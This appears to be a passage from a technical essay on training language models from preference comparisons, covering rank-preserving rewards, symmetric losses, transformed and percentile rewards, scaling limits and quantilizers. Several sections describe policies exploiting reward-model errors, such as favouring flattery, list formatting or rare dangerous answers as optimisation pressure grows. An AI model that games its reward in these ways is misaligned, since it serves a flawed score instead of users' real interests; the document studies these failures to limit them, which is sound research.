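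The theorem also implies that training on a correct ranking is an improvement even if the agent knows only the order of the true rewards, not the distances between them. Any increasing change to the true rewards preserves their ranking, so a reward that matched the ranking before the change still matches it. The trained policy therefore has a higher average than the reference policy on every admissible scale, which means it stochastically dominates the reference policy.

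Nishimori and colleagues also show how to obtain such a reward. The judge must choose the better response more than half the time, every pair must have some chance of appearing, and there must be unlimited data. A broad class of *loss functions*, which measure how badly a reward model fits the judge's choices, then lead to a rank-preserving reward. They recommend *symmetric* losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant C, where z is the learned gap in favour of the response that the judge chose. If random errors flip a share ε of the choices, the average loss for a pair becomes

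(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εC.

With a symmetric loss, errors shrink the differences in loss between reward models, but the same model still has the lowest loss as long as ε is below one half. However, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the rewards. The logistic loss, the usual choice with the Bradley–Terry model, can also recover the distances between rewards but lacks this protection against errors.

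In the first experiment, reward models learned from pairs of images of handwritten digits, with the larger digit counting as better. When 40 per cent of the choices were flipped at random, two symmetric losses ordered 69 and 71 per cent of new pairs correctly, and the logistic loss 58 per cent. The second experiment used a language model with three billion parameters, trained on two sets of comparisons. With the same share of choices flipped, one symmetric loss produced responses that a judging model preferred to a comparison response 82.1 per cent of the time on the first set and 60.7 per cent on the second. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 79.6 and 55.5 per cent. The symmetric loss also did slightly better than DPO when no choices were flipped, so giving up the distances did not visibly hurt performance.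 However, the flips in these tests were equally likely for all pairs, whereas real judges make more mistakes when two responses are similar.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees a gain, but the gain may be tiny. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 1. Two sets of learned rewards can put the outcomes in the same order as the true rewards and still give very different gains. Learned rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 raise the average true reward by only 0.007, while learned rewards of 0, 1 and 10 raise it by almost 1.

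The distances between rewards matter more when a policy has to serve many prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a birthday message and another asks about a drug dose, and each has two equally likely responses. The better birthday message is worth 1 more than the other, and the better answer about the dose is worth 10 more. With correct rewards and λ = 1, the trained policy writes the better message 73 per cent of the time and the better answer about the dose almost always, for an average gain of 2.6. If the reward model swaps the two gaps, the policy almost always writes the better birthday message but gives the better answer about the dose only 73 per cent of the time. The average gain falls to 1.4, even though both policies diverge equally far from the reference policy and rank every pair of responses correctly.

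Responses with uncertain results, as medical advice often has, raise a further difficulty. The theorem assumes that each response already has a true reward. If two pieces of advice lead to the prospects S and G, the order of the results does not determine which advice has the higher reward. The reward model therefore has no true ranking to preserve until someone ranks the two prospects.

### Choosing a scale for a purpose

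Since any increasing transformation of the rewards agrees with the ranking, a designer can choose the one that suits the purpose of training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one from an explicit goal. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen benchmark response. The trained model should write what the reference policy would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's reference probability by its chance of being good. Penalised training with λ = 1 multiplies it by e^(reward), so the right reward is the logarithm of that chance. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is

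log σ(r(response) − r(benchmark)).

The transformed reward rises almost in step with the original reward r well below the benchmark, but soon levels off above it. Suppose two responses beat the benchmark 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. Training on the original rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about ten, while training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart. If they are right, the tenfold shift mostly amplifies noise.

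Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model, with comparisons of how helpful and how harmless responses are. For helpfulness, the benchmark was the 85th percentile of rewards for the model's own responses to the prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". At every level of divergence, the policies trained on transformed rewards had higher win rates under two separate evaluating models. Those policies also relied less on shortcuts that the reward model scored too highly, such as writing answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. The benchmark has to suit the prompt. When they used a benchmark reward of zero for every prompt, the transformation did worse than the original rewards.

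The scale matters again when a designer adds two rewards. Suppose one response beats the benchmark 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. Their original rewards have the same sum. The transformed rewards favour the first response by a factor of 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is about 0.45. If the two judgements are independent, these products are the chances that each response is good in both respects. Transforming two rewards before adding them can therefore change which of N responses ranks first, which transforming a single reward cannot do. Wang and colleagues found that transforming rewards before adding them improved both best-of-N selection and training.

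This method needs more than order because it uses the Bradley–Terry gaps to calculate how often a response would beat the benchmark. If judges never erred, each response's chance of being good would be 0 or 1. The method would then sample from the reference policy's responses that beat the benchmark, and it would need only the order of the rewards to do so.

### Percentiles as rewards

A simpler way to turn an order into numbers is to give each response a *percentile reward*, the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher on the same prompt. Three equally likely responses with different rewards get percentile rewards of 1/3, 2/3 and 1, however far apart the original rewards were. *InfAlign* (2024) uses percentile rewards but calls them calibrated rewards. If no single response has much probability, the percentiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread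 evenly from 0 to 1 for every prompt and every reward model. A policy's average percentile is then its chance of beating a random response from the reference policy, so training on percentiles maximises this win rate, subject to the penalty. *InfAlign* also applies a function to the percentiles, which the designer chooses to suit how the model will be used, for instance with best-of-N selection.

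The even spread solves a computational problem. To find the optimal policy's probabilities, we need the constant that makes them sum to 1, which for the original rewards is a sum over all possible responses. Rare responses with very high rewards can dominate this sum. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that for normally distributed rewards and λ = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. With percentile rewards, the constant is the same for every prompt:

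∫₀¹ e^(t/λ) dt = λ(e^(1/λ) − 1).

Developers can therefore train on individual scored responses, without pairing them and without generating new ones during training.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with this method, which they call QRPO. They also trained 225 each with DPO and SimPO, which learn from preferences, and REBEL, which learns from differences between the original rewards. The first four columns give win rates, in per cent, on a test of general chat that corrects for response length. The headings give the starting model and the training data. The last column gives the average percentage of tests passed on programming problems.

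| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |

QRPO was ahead on the Llama model and about level with its best rival on Mistral. The comparison with REBEL is the most relevant, because both methods had the same reward scores but only REBEL used the distances between them. QRPO did better in every column, although the comparison does not isolate the effect of using distances, since REBEL also differs in learning from pairs. QRPO also needed very little information. On the Magpie-Air data, Matrenok and colleagues estimated each percentile from a single response by the reference policy, so each training reward was 1 if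 the training response scored at least as high as that response and 0 otherwise.

Percentile rewards do not change when we rescale the original rewards, but the distances between them depend on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy writes the middle of the three responses 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The percentiles become 0.1, 0.9 and 1, so the gap between the middle response and the best shrinks from 1/3 to 1/10. With λ = 0.1, training now multiplies the ratio of the best response's probability to the middle one's by 2.7 instead of 28, even though nobody's opinion of the responses has changed. Similarly, when an agent numbered outcomes by their place in the order, adding outcomes between two others widened the gap between those two.

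Percentiles also fix the trade-off between prompts, since a move from the 50th to the 90th percentile counts equally for the birthday message and for the drug dose. A designer who doesn't know how much each prompt matters may find this a sensible default, but users may disagree.

The shape of the scale matters less when the penalty is weak. Matrenok and colleagues show that for a wide class of increasing functions of the percentile, the optimal policy is the same once the penalty weight λ is small enough. That policy is close to best-of-N selection with N = 1/λ + 1. With λ = 0.1, N is 11, and the chance that a response falls in the reference policy's top tenth is 63 per cent under percentile training and 69 per cent under best-of-11 selection.

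### How much comparisons can deliver

If developers raise N or weaken the penalty far enough, the policy starts to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the true reward first rises with the square root of the divergence, then stalls or falls. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias worked out in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* how the possible gain also depends on the number of comparisons.

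In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and an average divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the reference policy. The part with M follows from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The comparisons reveal nothing about the rest, so a policy can do no better than to pick the best relevant response among those compared, and the expected maximum of many normal rewards grows very slowly with their number. If p = 0.1, this limit is 3.3σ for 1,000 comparisons and only 4.9σ for a million. Extra divergence is useful only up to about log(pM), so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

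The limit is the same whether judges make no errors or err as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and it would still hold if we knew the exact rewards of all the compared responses. Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that uses only an errorless ranking and, for large M and K, comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit. So for finding a high-reward response, knowing the distances between rewards adds little to knowing their order. This assumes that all rewards come from one normal distribution, which makes extremely bad responses very rare.

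Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward that each smaller model could deliver grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with errorless comparisons and 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. A formula using log M fitted almost as well, though tests favoured the square root for the larger models trained on errorless comparisons. The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula, and nobody has yet tested the formula with human judges.

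### Sampling from the top fraction

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search by rank. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's responses and draws one at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.01 it draws from the best hundredth. Wang and colleagues' method becomes a quantilizer if judges never err, and a benchmark at the 85th percentile corresponds to q = 0.15.

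A quantilizer multiplies the probability of each response by at most 1/q. So for any cost that is never negative,

average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the reference policy.

If the reference policy causes a serious accident once in a million responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. The same limit of a hundredfold increase applies to costs that the reward model doesn't measure, including costs that nobody has thought of. Taylor also shows that no other policy with the same guarantee for every possible cost has a higher expected reward.

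Other methods based on rank have similar guarantees. Best-of-N selection multiplies a response's probability by at most N, and training on percentiles multiplies it by not much more than 1/λ. Penalised maximisation of the original rewards has no such limit. Suppose the reference policy writes a dangerous response once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly gives that response 40 and every other response 0. With λ = 1, the policy trained on these rewards writes the dangerous response almost every time. Even if the designer caps the divergence at 1, the policy can write it about 6 per cent of the time. Under best-of-4 selection, it appears at most four times in a billion, however large the mistaken reward. This is a strong reason to prefer ranks when a reward model may score a few responses very wrongly.

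The guarantee limits harm only relative to the reference policy. If that policy causes harm once in 1,000 responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 might cause harm every time. The guarantee also assumes that the harm from a response doesn't depend on how many other people receive the same one. A share tip may be harmless when one person follows it but disruptive when a million people receive it. If a system quantilizes separately at each of several steps, the factors multiply, so two steps with q = 0.01 could make a harmful sequence 10,000 times as likely.

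Taylor ranks actions by expected utility, which requires knowing how much better one result is than another when the results are uncertain. An agent that knows only the order of the results could rank actions by a quantile rule instead. The guarantee about costs would still hold, because it does not depend on how the agent ranks the actions.

### Wrong rankings and rare disasters

The main objection to relying on order is that rescaling the rewards does not correct a wrong ranking. If judges prefer flattery to accuracy, best-of-N selection will produce more flattery as N grows. Suppose the reference policy writes a persuasive but dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model ranks it first. Best-of-100 selection then returns it 9.5 per cent of the time. The improvement theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the better response wins most comparisons. That assumption can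 hold when judges make random errors, but it fails when most of them share a bias towards the worse response.

The distances between rewards determine whether the selected responses are still better on average than the reference policy's. If every other answer improves by 1, best-of-100 selection does more harm than good once the dangerous answer results in a loss of more than about 10. We cannot determine from the order of the answers whether the loss is that large. A reward model with distances would not fix the judges' mistake, since it would learn from the same judges and could increase exploitation of the error.

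Order can also mislead when every comparison is correct. Suppose one treatment cures patients slightly faster than another but kills one patient in 10,000. Judges who see one result of each treatment will prefer the faster one 9,999 times out of 10,000, and each judgement will be right about the results shown. A reward model fitted to these judgements ranks the faster treatment higher, although many patients would refuse the risk. Adding distances from the Bradley–Terry model makes the problem worse, because such consistent choices imply a gap of 9.2 in favour of the faster treatment. To correct this, the developer would have to ask judges about the risk itself, for example whether they would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death for a slightly faster recovery.

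If judges know the risks and rank dangerous responses last, methods based on order avoid those responses well. When one response in 1,000 is dangerous and ranks at the bottom, best-of-4 selection returns it only if all four draws are dangerous, which has a one-in-a-trillion chance. But ranks are relative, so if every response to a prompt is dangerous, one of them still ranks first and has a percentile of 1. To guard against this, the developer can include a fixed benchmark in the ranking, such as a refusal to answer, and return the refusal whenever it ranks above the selected response. This precaution uses only the order, but the judges must already have decided which risks make an answer worse than no answer.
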